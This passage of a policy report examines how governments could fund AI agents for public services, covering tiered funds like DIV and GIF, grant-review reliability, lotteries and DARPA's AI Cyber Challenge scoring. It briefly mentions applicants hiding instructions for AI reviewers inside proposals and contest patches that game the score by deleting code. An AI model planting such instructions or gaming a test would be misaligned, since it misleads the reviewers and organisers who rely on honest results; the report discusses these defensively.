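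C$10,000 can't turn that rough version into a public service. It is roughly €6,000, about the cost of the benefits adviser's 300-case safety test, which leaves nothing for salaries, connection to a benefits office's computers or technical support. The spending records also show that teams had to meet few requirements. The agreements ran from 24 to 31 March 2026, and the expected result, "innovative AI solutions to solve public sector challenges", was too vague for anyone to check whether a team had achieved it.

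Canada said that winning ideas might receive further research and eventually be deployed in a G7 country. As of 31 March, the Government of Canada's main page on the challenge, *G7 AI Challenge* (2026), listed no adoptions. That was only two weeks after the awards, too soon to conclude that the projects had failed. However, the published terms set aside no money for deployment and named no office that would try the winning ideas.

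The G7's promised catalogue does little to fill that gap. The Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory* links to catalogues kept by individual governments, some of which are only in French or German. It does not list the challenge's winners.

Other competitions plan for use from the start. In a 2026 challenge run by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, up to three teams for each problem may receive 500,000 rupees to refine an existing product, and one of them may then win a one-year order worth up to 5 million rupees. The East Europe Foundation's *GovTech Lab Ukraine winners announced* (2026) reports that three start-ups will each get up to $100,000 to test their products with a government partner. One will work with the Ministry of Justice to help staff in the free legal aid system answer people's questions. A G7 challenge could copy both approaches, although neither competition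 is a joint fund. If the seven countries and the EU each put in C$50,000, they could pay for four pilots of C$100,000, each with an office that had agreed to take part.

### Paying more as the evidence grows

In tiered funding, a fund gives many projects a little money, then larger sums to those that prove useful. It resembles the safety stage gates for the benefits adviser, except that a project moves up by showing that it helps people at a reasonable cost.

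Suppose a fund has 20 ideas for agents that help claimants, and two of them would work. Giving each idea €1 million would cost €20 million, or €10 million per success. A tiered fund could spend €50,000 on a pilot of each idea, €300,000 on a proper trial of each of the best six, and €1 million on each of the two that worked. That comes to €4.8 million, or €2.4 million per success.

Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. If the pilot and the trial each wrongly reject one good idea in five, a good idea has only a 64% chance of passing both. The fund can then expect 1.28 successes for about €4.1 million, or €3.2 million each. This is still much cheaper than paying for everything, but the fund will sometimes drop good ideas, particularly those that take a long time to show results.

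USAID, the American government's aid agency, opened the best-known tiered fund, Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), in 2010. DIV accepted ideas from any sector and any kind of organisation. By 2022 it had received 11,762 applications and made 252 awards, worth $172 million, according to USAID (2022). Half of its partners had never worked with the agency before.

The economist Michael Kremer, who also helped design the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, co-founded DIV. In *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, Kremer (2023) gives figures for the 43 awards DIV made to 41 innovations from 2010 to 2012.

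| Stage | Awards | Money | People reached | People reached per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (under $100,000) | 24 | $2.4m | 19.9m | 8.3 |
| Test (under $1m) | 18 | $9.6m | 77.3m | 8.1 |
| Move to large scale (under $15m) | 1 | $7.4m | 2.2m | 0.3 |

Kremer's slides give 3.3 for the last figure, but 2.2 million people divided by $7.4 million is 0.3. A single award is also weak evidence about large grants. It is more useful to know that some very small grants led to products that reached millions of people. Most of the money for that expansion came from elsewhere, so the products cost more than the pilot grants alone suggest.

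A talk abstract for the underlying paper, NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), says innovations spread more often when they have a low cost per person, are distributed through an existing government or large business, and are tested in rigorous trials run with economists. This is a reason to offer the benefits adviser through benefits offices from the start instead of trying to get 200,000 people to download an app.

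### How DIV calculated its return

Kremer worked with Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas to estimate what this early portfolio was worth. For each successful product, they multiplied the number of people it reached by the net benefit per person. They then credited DIV with a share of that benefit equal to its share of the money spent developing the product.

For example, DIV put $430,000 into affordable reading glasses. A trial had found that glasses made tea pickers 22% more productive, and the economists cautiously assumed half that gain. The project distributed 6.8 million pairs. DIV had paid 5% of the development costs, so it took credit for 5% of the benefits, or $31.8 million. The total benefit was therefore about $636 million, or $94 a pair.

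DIV could not measure the benefit of every project. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* explains that nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, and only five of those nine had good enough data. The economists compared the total benefits of those five with the cost of all 41, as if the other 36 had achieved nothing. The five produced $281 million in benefits up to 2019 and the whole portfolio cost $16 million, a return of about $17 for every dollar.

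#### A few large successes

Most of the return came from just three projects. Water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and digital monitoring of staff attendance account for 88% of the $281 million. The glasses and a road safety campaign in Kenyan minibuses account for the other $34 million. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this with venture capital, where a few "superstar" investments pay for all the failures.

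A fund that depends on rare successes needs many projects. If each project has a 5 in 41 chance of being a large success, a fund with 41 projects will almost certainly have at least one large success, but a fund with seven has a 40% chance of having none. A joint fund that backs seven agents and has no large success after five years may therefore still have chosen its projects well.

The method also assumes that the 36 other projects did no harm on balance. That is plausible for a better cooking stove that nobody bought. The assumption is less safe for AI agents, because an agent that leaks claimants' data or files thousands of wrong claims can do more damage than the grant was worth. A fund for agents should subtract known harm from the total, including harm caused by projects it has abandoned.

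#### What the $17 leaves out

The main weakness is additionality, because paying 5% of the development costs doesn't mean that DIV caused 5% of the benefits. DIV caused none of them if another donor would have stepped in, and all of them if the project would have collapsed without it. Kremer acknowledges in his slides that the method "does not get at counterfactual", and discloses that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations.

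DIV would still have broken even had it caused only 6% of the benefits credited to it, provided the estimates of those benefits are right. It was probably worth its cost, but its $17 return is a poor prediction of what another fund would earn.

The figure has also risen a great deal. Devex, an international aid news service, reported a return of at least $3 per dollar in 2019. The Center for Global Development gives later estimates of $5 and then $17, as the economists updated their data and counted more kinds of benefit. *Testing bright ideas*, from DIV's successor, DIV Fund, now puts it at $39. Some increase is natural because successful products keep reaching people, but a fund can compare its return with DIV's only if it uses the same method and number of years.

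Pritchett (2019), a development economist, objects more broadly to this kind of work. Countries escape poverty mainly through national development, including more productive economies and more capable governments, and Pritchett argues that this brings gains orders of magnitude larger than better individual programmes do. The same argument applies to AI in public services. Before paying for an agent that helps people fill in a 40-page benefit form, a government should ask whether it could shorten the form.

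### Sharing credit in the Global Innovation Fund

The Global Innovation Fund (GIF) is closer to a joint government fund, since several governments have backed it. It invests in early-stage innovations for poor people in developing countries. GIF's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applied a version of DIV's method to 38 innovations that the fund supported between 2015 and 2018. It found a return of at least $5 for every dollar, again counting only five successes.

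| Innovation | Total net benefit | Credited to GIF | GIF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Acre Fund | $710m | $71m | 10% |
| Development Media International | $526m | $343m | 65% |
| Educational Initiatives | $188m | $47m | 25% |
| Paga | $157m | $61m | 39% |
| Lively Minds | $99m | $61m | 62% |
| All five | $1,681m | $582m | 35% |

Development Media International's radio campaigns about family planning account for 59% of the benefit credited to GIF, partly because GIF used two methods of sharing credit. Where it could separate the cost of developing an innovation from the cost of running it, GIF claimed credit in proportion to its share of the development cost. Where it couldn't, and it believed the project would have failed or struggled without that round of funding, it claimed credit in proportion to its share of the round. If GIF had claimed only 10% of the radio campaigns' benefit,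 as it did for One Acre Fund, its total would have halved to about $292 million.

GIF says there is no single correct way to allocate credit. A fund with several governments has an extra reason to agree on a method before it starts, because otherwise each government could claim full credit for the same success when it reports to its own parliament. *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, a 2018 working paper on public investment in private companies, warns that rigorous proof of additionality may remain out of reach and looks at circumstantial evidence instead. For an AI fund, such evidence could include letters from other funders who had turned the project down.

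A high return also doesn't show that poor people received the benefits. GIF's calculation counts gains to everyone, including people above the income limit for the group it aims to help. Measuring benefits in money can also favour the rich. An agent that saves an hour each for 10,000 people who earn €40 an hour produces a gain of €400,000, while one that does the same for 30,000 people who earn €10 an hour produces only €300,000, although it helps three times as many people. GIF keeps a separate measure that counts only poor people, and an inclusive AI fund should do the same.

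### After the American aid cuts

Despite its record, DIV closed in early 2025 after the Trump administration ordered USAID to stop work, as Devex's *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government* reports. The government hadn't paid some grantees for work they had already done. ImpactAlpha's *Open Road raises $14 million to bridge funding gaps* describes a lender that offered them emergency loans and expected to turn most of them into gifts, because it doubted that the government would ever pay.

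DIV's leaders reopened it as an independent charity, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors, according to Fortune (2026). The DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* says that $20 million was for projects that had lost their American grants, and that the other $28 million would last four years. That is $7 million a year, compared with the $30 million Congress set aside for DIV in 2021. The largest grant has fallen from $15 million to $1.5 million, according to the DIV Fund's *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*.

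The cuts also affected other funders. Devex's *The DIV Fund* reports that applications to France's Fund for Innovation in Development, which France modelled on DIV, rose by 80% in 2025.

Tiered funding is especially vulnerable to sudden cuts because the early grants are only worthwhile if money is available for the later ones. Even a joint fund would be short of money if its largest member left mid-round. Governments could reduce that risk by paying the full cost of each stage into a separate account before it begins. A team that loses its next grant could then at least finish its trial and publish the results.

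### Funds for public-interest AI

Governments already support several international programmes for AI with a social purpose. In their 2025 statement, the G7 leaders said they want to align initiatives including Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, and AI for Development, which Canada and Britain support. Some members also plan to strengthen the AI for Development Funders Collaborative. These plans commit the governments to cooperate but not to spend, because the statement attaches no sums to them.

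Programmes like these often report how many people they have reached. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, for example, says that Germany's FAIR Forward has reached more than 180,000 learners in developing countries. In that figure, someone who watched one video could count as much as someone who learned to build a tool for local farmers. DIV's method would require the programme to measure what a typical learner gained, then compare the total gain across all learners with the programme's cost.

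Before creating a new fund for agents, governments should check how much each of these programmes has paid out, to whom, and what changed for users. Putting the money into an existing programme with a good record may be better than setting up a new fund with its own staff and rules.

### Do social criteria dilute quality?

A fund that requires open code, support for ten languages, a charity partner and a low price may end up rejecting its best proposals. The size of this effect depends on the number of criteria. Suppose 100 teams apply for seven grants and each criterion rules out a fifth of them, independently of the other criteria and of the quality of the work. Quality scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

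| Compulsory social criteria | Proposals that meet them all | Average quality of the seven funded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 69 |
| 2 | 64 | 67 |
| 4 | 41 | 64 |
| 6 | 26 | 62 |

Using two criteria barely reduces the fund's advantage over choosing at random, but using six reduces it by more than a third. Large organisations with professional grant writers would also find it easier to meet all six on paper, so a long list could exclude the small teams it was meant to help.

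The calculation overstates the problem when a criterion is part of quality. An AI benefits adviser that blind people can't use is a worse adviser, so reviewers who rejected it for that reason would not be sacrificing quality. Open code is different, because a closed product may help claimants just as much. The fund should require open code only if other governments intend to reuse it.

DIV shows that a fund can have a social purpose without many social criteria. Its successor judges projects on evidence of impact, cost-effectiveness and whether they could last at large scale. It reaches poor people mainly because it funds work on their problems. An AI fund could do the same by opening a call for agents that help people claim benefits in minority languages, rather than a general call with extra marks for inclusion.

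Tiered funding makes the remaining criteria easier to meet. For a €50,000 pilot, the fund might ask only who has the problem and how the team knows. Before the €300,000 trial, it could require a plan to test the agent with carers and blind users, and include the cost of testing in the grant. It could wait until the €1 million stage to apply the price limit and require the code's release, when the team knows what the agent costs to run and other governments can see whether they want it.

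## Selecting projects fairly and fast enough

Tiered funding requires choosing projects well at every tier, and soon enough that they still matter when the money arrives. This is harder with AI agents than with most technologies, because the agents can change a great deal during the selection process.

### The usual sequence

Most public research funders screen applications, send the better ones to outside reviewers, ask a panel to decide, and then sign contracts. The Alignment Project followed this order and asked only shortlisted teams for a full application. The UK AI Security Institute gave applicants the dates below in 2025.

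| Stage | What it adds | What it costs | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of short forms | Removes ineligible and weak proposals cheaply | A good idea with a poor summary may fail | 10 to 17 September |
| Full application | A detailed plan and budget, with advice from an assigned researcher | Weeks of each team's time | Until 15 October |
| Outside review and panel | Specialists look for technical flaws, and the panel settles disagreements | Experts' time, and a search for people with no ties to the applicants | Decision by 5 to 19 November |
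| Contract | Fixes payments, ownership and safety conditions | Legal and financial checks, repeated in every country in a virtual common pot | Two weeks to sign, and up to two more to start |

The institute opened the call on 30 July and planned to decide in less than four months. It announced the winners in February 2026, nearly seven months later, though some teams had probably heard earlier. The number of applications may explain part of the delay. The short form allowed 1,200 words on the problem, the plan and the budget, so 800 forms could contain almost a million words. The timetable left a week to assess them.

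Private donors can be slow too. An American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that it needs about five months at best to get from call to payment, and that board approval and paying organisations abroad slow it down.

### How much agents change in seven months

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it would grow nearly fourfold in seven months.

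The length of a task here means how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times people on most of its tasks, runs the agent on each task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon will fail about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though it may finish such a task in a few minutes.

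The tasks in that suite are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a horizon four times as long doesn't make an agent four times as useful to a benefits office. The same multiple can also mean different amounts of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

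The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10%, horizons would grow by a factor of between 3.4 and 4.5 over seven months.

The trend may not hold for messy work, which is the more serious doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. So a fund should take the fourfold figure seriously for agents that write or attack software, but expect slower change in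 a benefits office.

#### Which research goes out of date

A measurement of what one model can do goes out of date fastest. Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that threat scenarios become obsolete while they are preparing a project, and that newer models overtake their baselines before the results are final. A test that other teams can rerun on the next model stays useful much longer than the first set of scores. A study of how often tired caseworkers miss an agent's mistakes also stays useful much longer, because caseworkers change slowly.

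Theoretical projects can lose their value for a different reason. A theorem about how agents cooperate stays true, but an AI agent may be able to prove it for a few pounds before the grant begins. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful.

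A fund could therefore ask applicants which parts of the work they expect agents to be doing by the time the project starts, and pay mainly for the rest, such as choosing the question, designing the tests and working with real claimants.

### What applicants spend

Competitions also burden applicants, mostly by taking up their unpaid time. Suppose, as a guess, that each short form for the Alignment Project took five days and each full application another 20, and that a day's work costs £400. The 800 short forms would have taken 4,000 days and the 101 full applications 2,020, at a total cost of about £2.4 million, or 9% of the £27 million fund. If a short form took only two days, the total would fall to about £1.4 million.

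The short form saved a lot of work. If all 800 teams had spent 20 days on a full application, the cost would have been £6.4 million, nearly a quarter of the fund. The actual cost would have been lower, because some teams would have given up.

The same process would require far too much work for small grants. Under the first set of assumptions, applicants' effort cost £40,000 for every project that won. That is 9% of the average £450,000 grant but 80% of a £50,000 pilot. A fund that offers pilots should choose them from two-page applications.

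### How far reviewers agree

All this effort is easier to justify if review picks out the best projects. The best-known test, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments.

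According to UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reviewers' scores varied partly because they gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Each reviewer was consistent, giving worse scores when there were more weaknesses.

Panel discussion doesn't solve this. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Panel members had persuaded one another, and a different panel would have chosen different winners.

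That was a simulation with few applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 real reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated *r*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, at 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. Averaging *k* independent reviews raises the reliability to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

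At Norway's research council, where *r* is 0.23, three reviews give a reliability of 0.47. It takes eleven reviews to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability. For the Alignment Project's 101 full applications, that would mean 1,111 reviews. At half a day each, they would cost about £220,000, less than 1% of the fund. Finding the reviewers might be harder, because each proposal would need eleven experts on agent safety who have no connection with the applicants.

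Hesselberg and colleagues found no easy way to reduce disagreement between reviewers. Reviewers' stable habits explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for harsh markers would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed roughly 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by 6%.

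*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among the experts who assessed the EU's research fellowships and training networks, even before they met to discuss each proposal. The study is hard to compare directly with those that found low agreement, because it used different statistics and a different review process, but it suggests that low agreement isn't inevitable.

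Reviewers seem better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this gap is due to chance, because two reviewers will often both say no when most applications fall below the funding line. The result still supports the earlier suspicion that a panel can't tell the eighth-best proposal from the fourteenth.

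#### Proposals that cross disciplines

Work on agents often combines computer science with economics, law or psychology, and such proposals may do worse in review. Bromham and colleagues (2016) studied 18,476 proposals to an Australian Research Council programme between 2010 and 2014. According to Nature Asia, they measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was by the mix of fields it covered and how different those fields were. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded, whatever their main field or the number of fields involved.

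The data can't show whether reviewers undervalued these proposals or the proposals were weaker. The Paris Peace Forum suspects that reviewers undervalued them, because the disadvantage shrinks where funders don't organise review by discipline.

Averaging separate scores can lead a panel to reject such a proposal. Suppose an economist gives a study of agent markets 9 out of 10, and a computer scientist gives it 5 because the code is routine. It averages 7 and ranks below a conventional proposal with two 8s. If the two reviewers have to write one joint assessment, the economist can explain why routine code is enough.

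### Drawing lots among the good proposals

If reviewers can't rank strong proposals reliably, a fund can use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the fund draws lots among some or all of the rest. Pier and her co-authors recommended this, according to UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, began testing a partial lottery in 2017 in Experiment!, a scheme for daring research ideas. *To fund or not to fund?* describes the steps. Staff checked that applications fitted the scheme. A jury read them without seeing the applicants' names, rejected those that weren't good enough and chose its favourites. The foundation's legal officer oversaw a draw among the remaining good proposals. The scheme funded 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications, according to *The troubles with peer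 review for allocating research funding*.

*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (October 2026) reports that the grantees became more diverse, with more women and more early-career researchers. It also reports that projects chosen by lottery produced as many publications and patent applications as those the jury favoured.

One possible explanation for this result is that the jury couldn't pick the best of the good proposals. Another is that publications and patents are too crude to show which daring ideas succeeded. Hiding applicants' names may also account for some of the extra diversity. The lottery did no visible harm, but the foundation still needed a jury, so the lottery didn't save much time.

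Other funders have made either less or more use of lotteries. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels at the Swiss National Science Foundation drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications, all near the funding line. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lot among eligible proposals, which reviewers don't rank. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that such schemes could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want to win on merit.

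A randomised trial would give better evidence. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a trial for a British health programme that would compare how much patients benefit from projects chosen by lot and from those chosen by committee. One practical problem is that strong applicants might take their proposals elsewhere.

Governments have an extra reason to be careful with lotteries, because one country's applicants could all lose. Suppose reviewers agree to fund 50 of 101 proposals and reject 11, and the other 40 enter a lottery for the last ten grants. If four of the 40 come from one country, it has a 30% chance of winning none of those ten grants. A joint fund could hold a separate draw for each country's own money and one draw for the shared reserve. It should apply the minimum safety score before any draw, so that a dangerous project can't win funding by chance.

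Lotteries also favor teams that submit many proposals. Writing ten passable proposals used to take months but now takes less time. If each has a one in four chance of winning, a team that submits ten has about a 94% chance of winning at least once.

### Applications written by AI

In a policy notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in one round. From 25 September 2025, it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. It also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", and if it discovers the AI use later, it can disallow costs, end the grant or start a misconduct investigation.

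Ohio State University told its researchers that the full yearly cap on NIH applications would apply from January 2026, with training and conference grants exempt. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* already requires lead researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section of an application.

NIH said that relatively few researchers had been submitting more than six applications a year, and its notice doesn't include figures on how much the total has grown. The 40 applications show what AI makes possible, but they aren't evidence of a large increase across all applicants.

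A fund can still prepare for a surge in applications. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to complete a short form from five days to one, and five times as many teams apply to a fund like the Alignment Project. Applicants spend the same 4,000 days in total, but the fund has 4,000 forms to read, and the success rate falls from 7.5% to 1.5%.

A cap on applications is easier to enforce than a ban on AI-written text, because staff can't reliably prove who wrote a paragraph. A ban would also hurt small charities that use AI for the kind of help professors get from a university grants office. An inclusive fund could allow AI help, accept one proposal per lead researcher across all the member countries, and ask each shortlisted team to explain its plan in a 20-minute call. Calls with 101 teams would take about 34 hours, and the fund would need interpreters for people who struggle in English.

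Funders could also use AI to read applications, but they should be cautious about letting it choose the winners. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that is probably closer to judging a research plan than coding is. An applicant could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the proposal.

### Deciding every month

A fund can speed up by reviewing proposals faster or by opening more often. If it opens once a year, a team with a new idea waits six months on average for the next deadline. After its deadline, the Alignment Project took about five months to announce awards, although it had planned on about two. With METR's doubling time, these delays work out as follows.

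| How often the fund decides | Deadline to award | Average total wait | Growth in agents' task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 5 months | 11 months | 8.3 times |
| Once a year | 2 months | 8 months | 4.7 times |
| Every month | 5 months | 5.5 months | 2.9 times |
| Every month | 2 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 times |

Opening for applications every month helps more than cutting three months from the review. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund adopted part of this approach. It was still taking applications three months after its launch, and the Institute invited teams to apply again under clearer rules. The changes included new research priorities, monthly payments and guidance on eligible costs, which had confused many applicants. They did not include monthly decisions or a deadline for decisions, so the fund shows that a public body can improve a call while it is open, but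 not how fast it can decide.

The drawback of monthly decisions is that the panel has to judge each proposal against a fixed standard, without seeing the rest of the year's competition. A £27 million fund spread over twelve months has £2.25 million a month, enough for five average projects, so it needs a rule for carrying money over when eight good ones arrive at once. In a joint fund, ministers would also have to let the panel commit money without asking every government each time.

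### Letting projects change course

Even if funders decided instantly, a one-year project would fall out of date, because the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow about tenfold during the grant. The team therefore needs permission to change its plan.

Suppose a team wins a grant to build a filter that stops one kind of hidden instruction. Four months later, a new model resists those instructions without a filter but is vulnerable to another kind. The team should spend its remaining money on the new attack. But if each payment depends on a milestone from the original plan, the team has a reason to finish a filter that is no longer needed. The Alignment Project tied its monthly payments to milestone reports, and its guidance for applicants didn't explain how to change a milestone.

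A contract could fix the research question and safety conditions but let the team change its models and methods. The team could also move up to a fifth of the budget after telling the fund. The fund would have two weeks to decide whether to approve larger changes, and the money for safety testing would stay protected. In a virtual common pot, the governments should name one agency to approve changes for the whole team. Otherwise a Canadian partner could start studying a new attack while its British colleagues were still waiting for permission to switch.

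## Running a prize contest for AI agents

A prize contest avoids the problem of changing plans halfway, because teams can use any method and switch at any time. But the organisers have to write a test in advance good enough to decide who gets several million dollars.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran in the United States from 2023 to 2025, is the best example of a prize contest for AI agents. Teams built systems that find and fix security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the contest. ARPA-H, an agency that funds health research, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technology and expertise.

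Both agencies belong to the same government, so the contest is evidence on how to design and run one, but not on how governments can pool money.

### Seven finalists and 143 hours

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code, the organisers' records and the results. Several of these researchers had competed, some on the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. A gift from the winning team also helped pay for the study. These ties make their criticisms of the contest more convincing than their praise.

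| Stage | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 42 teams competed for seven places | $2 million for each finalist |
| Rehearsals, April to June 2025 | Three unscored rounds | $100,000 of cloud computing for each team's development work |
| Final, from 26 June 2025 | About 143 hours without human help, on 53 tasks | Limits of $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models per team |
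| Results, August 2025 | Team Atlanta won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

The seven finalists each received $2 million before the final, a total of $14 million, well above the $8.5 million offered in the final. Teams kept this money regardless of how they placed, so small companies and university groups could afford to spend another year on their systems. As in the earlier two-round example, this part of the prize worked like a grant.

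The spending limits meant that a rich team could not win by renting more computers. Anything a team submitted after exceeding either limit scored nothing. No team used up its budget, so the limits probably did not restrict anyone.

The 48 scored tasks came from 24 widely used open-source programs. The organisers planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, because an AI model might have memorised the originals and their repairs. In 16 tasks the flaws could be anywhere in the program, while in the other 32 the system had to check a recent change to the code.

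ARPA-H joined to make sure the contest covered health care, and at least three of the programs handle medical images or records. None of those three contained a planted flaw, so the contest's headline success rates don't measure how well the systems work on that software, although the systems could still find real flaws in it. A government that joins a contest to get a particular problem solved should check that the problem counts towards the score.

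### How the scoring worked

DARPA based the points in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) on how much of a developer's time each kind of submission would save. The exact rules are in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

| Submission | Full points | Why it is worth that much |
|---|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash | 2 | It shows that a flaw exists, but somebody still has to fix it |
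| Patch: a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 | It does most of the developer's job |
| Verdict on whether somebody else's bug report is right | 1 | It saves the developer from checking the report |
| Bundle: a link between a proof, a patch and a bug report about the same flaw | Up to 7, or a deduction if the link is wrong | A correct link saves a lot of sorting, and a wrong one wastes time |

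The first three lose value over time. The multiplier is

0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

so an instant answer earns full points and a last-minute one earns half. For a verdict, the clock starts when the bug report arrives.

The total for each task is then multiplied by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions on that task that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a team loses almost nothing. At 50% it loses 6.25% of its points, at 40% about 13%, and at 25% about 32%.

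#### Scoring an invented submission

Suppose a task lasts ten hours. A system proves that a flaw exists after two hours and patches it after four. It also receives a bug report and, halfway between the report's arrival and the deadline, correctly judges it genuine. Finally, it links the proof, the patch and the report.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 × 0.9 | 1.80 |
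| Patch | 6 × 0.8 | 4.80 |
| Verdict | 1 × 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bundle | Half of (1.80 + 4.80), plus 3 for including the report | 6.30 |
| Total | | 13.65 |

The system also submitted three inputs that caused no crash and a patch that would not build. Only half of its eight submissions were therefore accurate, so its score is multiplied by 0.9375 and falls from 13.65 to 12.8.

If the bug report was genuine but described a different flaw, the bundle would be wrong. The system would lose 3.3 points instead of gaining 6.3, and its accuracy would fall to three in eight. Its score would drop to 3.4, compared with 6.6 if it had not linked anything. In this example, a system should submit the bundle if it estimates more than about a one-in-three chance that the link is correct.

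Zhang and colleagues give the lowest possible score for a bundle as −7 points, but the guide's formula gives −4. Under the formula, a wrong bundle loses the extra points for the report before the deduction. Teams were careful, and 91 of the 99 bundles were correct.

The accuracy penalty is mild by comparison. A developer who has to read eight submissions to find four good ones loses far more than 6% of the benefit. The organisers wanted teams to experiment, and automatic tests could reject many of the bad patches before a person saw them. A contest for benefits advisers should be much stricter, since a wrong claim can cost someone their rent. It could set a minimum accuracy, like the minimum safety score for grants, and give nothing to systems below it.

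Even this mild penalty cost one team $1.5 million. Theori would have finished second with 227 points, but it made bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks and lost 16.3 points. Trail of Bits lost only 0.6 points and overtook it.

#### Stopping teams from gaming the score

A patch can stop a crash in ways that no developer would accept. For example, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, a system could stop the crash by deleting every command that releases memory. The guide bans this. It also bans teams from looking for the organisers' coding style to identify flaws the organisers had planted.

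No list of this kind can be complete, so DARPA kept the right to add rules and to audit submissions after each round. If a dispute arose during a round, DARPA could give the teams a set of options and 24 hours to vote.

The verdicts on bug reports had a weakness that none of these rules covered. Eight of the 13 reports were genuine, so a program that approved every report would have got eight right. The two best-documented teams that judged reports mainly by asking an AI model got nine and ten. With so few reports, the contest could not show whether those systems were better than automatic approval. A few dozen more reports and an even split between genuine and false ones would have made a better test.

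### What the semifinal and rehearsals exposed

In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. A system that was good at repairs but bad at finding flaws therefore scored poorly. For the final, the organisers accepted patches without a proof and tested each one against every proof of the flaw it was meant to fix, including proofs from rival teams and the organisers.

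In the AIxCC finals, a patch scored nothing if another team's input could still trigger the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rewards teams for fixing the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one input. For example, suppose a program crashes on any name longer than 100 letters. If a team's patch blocks only the 150-letter name it used to find the flaw, another team's 101-letter name will still crash the program.

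Preparing each program separately for the semifinal also took a lot of engineering. The final instead used OSS-Fuzz, an existing system that automatically tests open-source software. This made the contest easier to run and closer to how developers already work. Finalists could also manage their own cloud computing, whereas the semifinal had confined them to a restricted environment.

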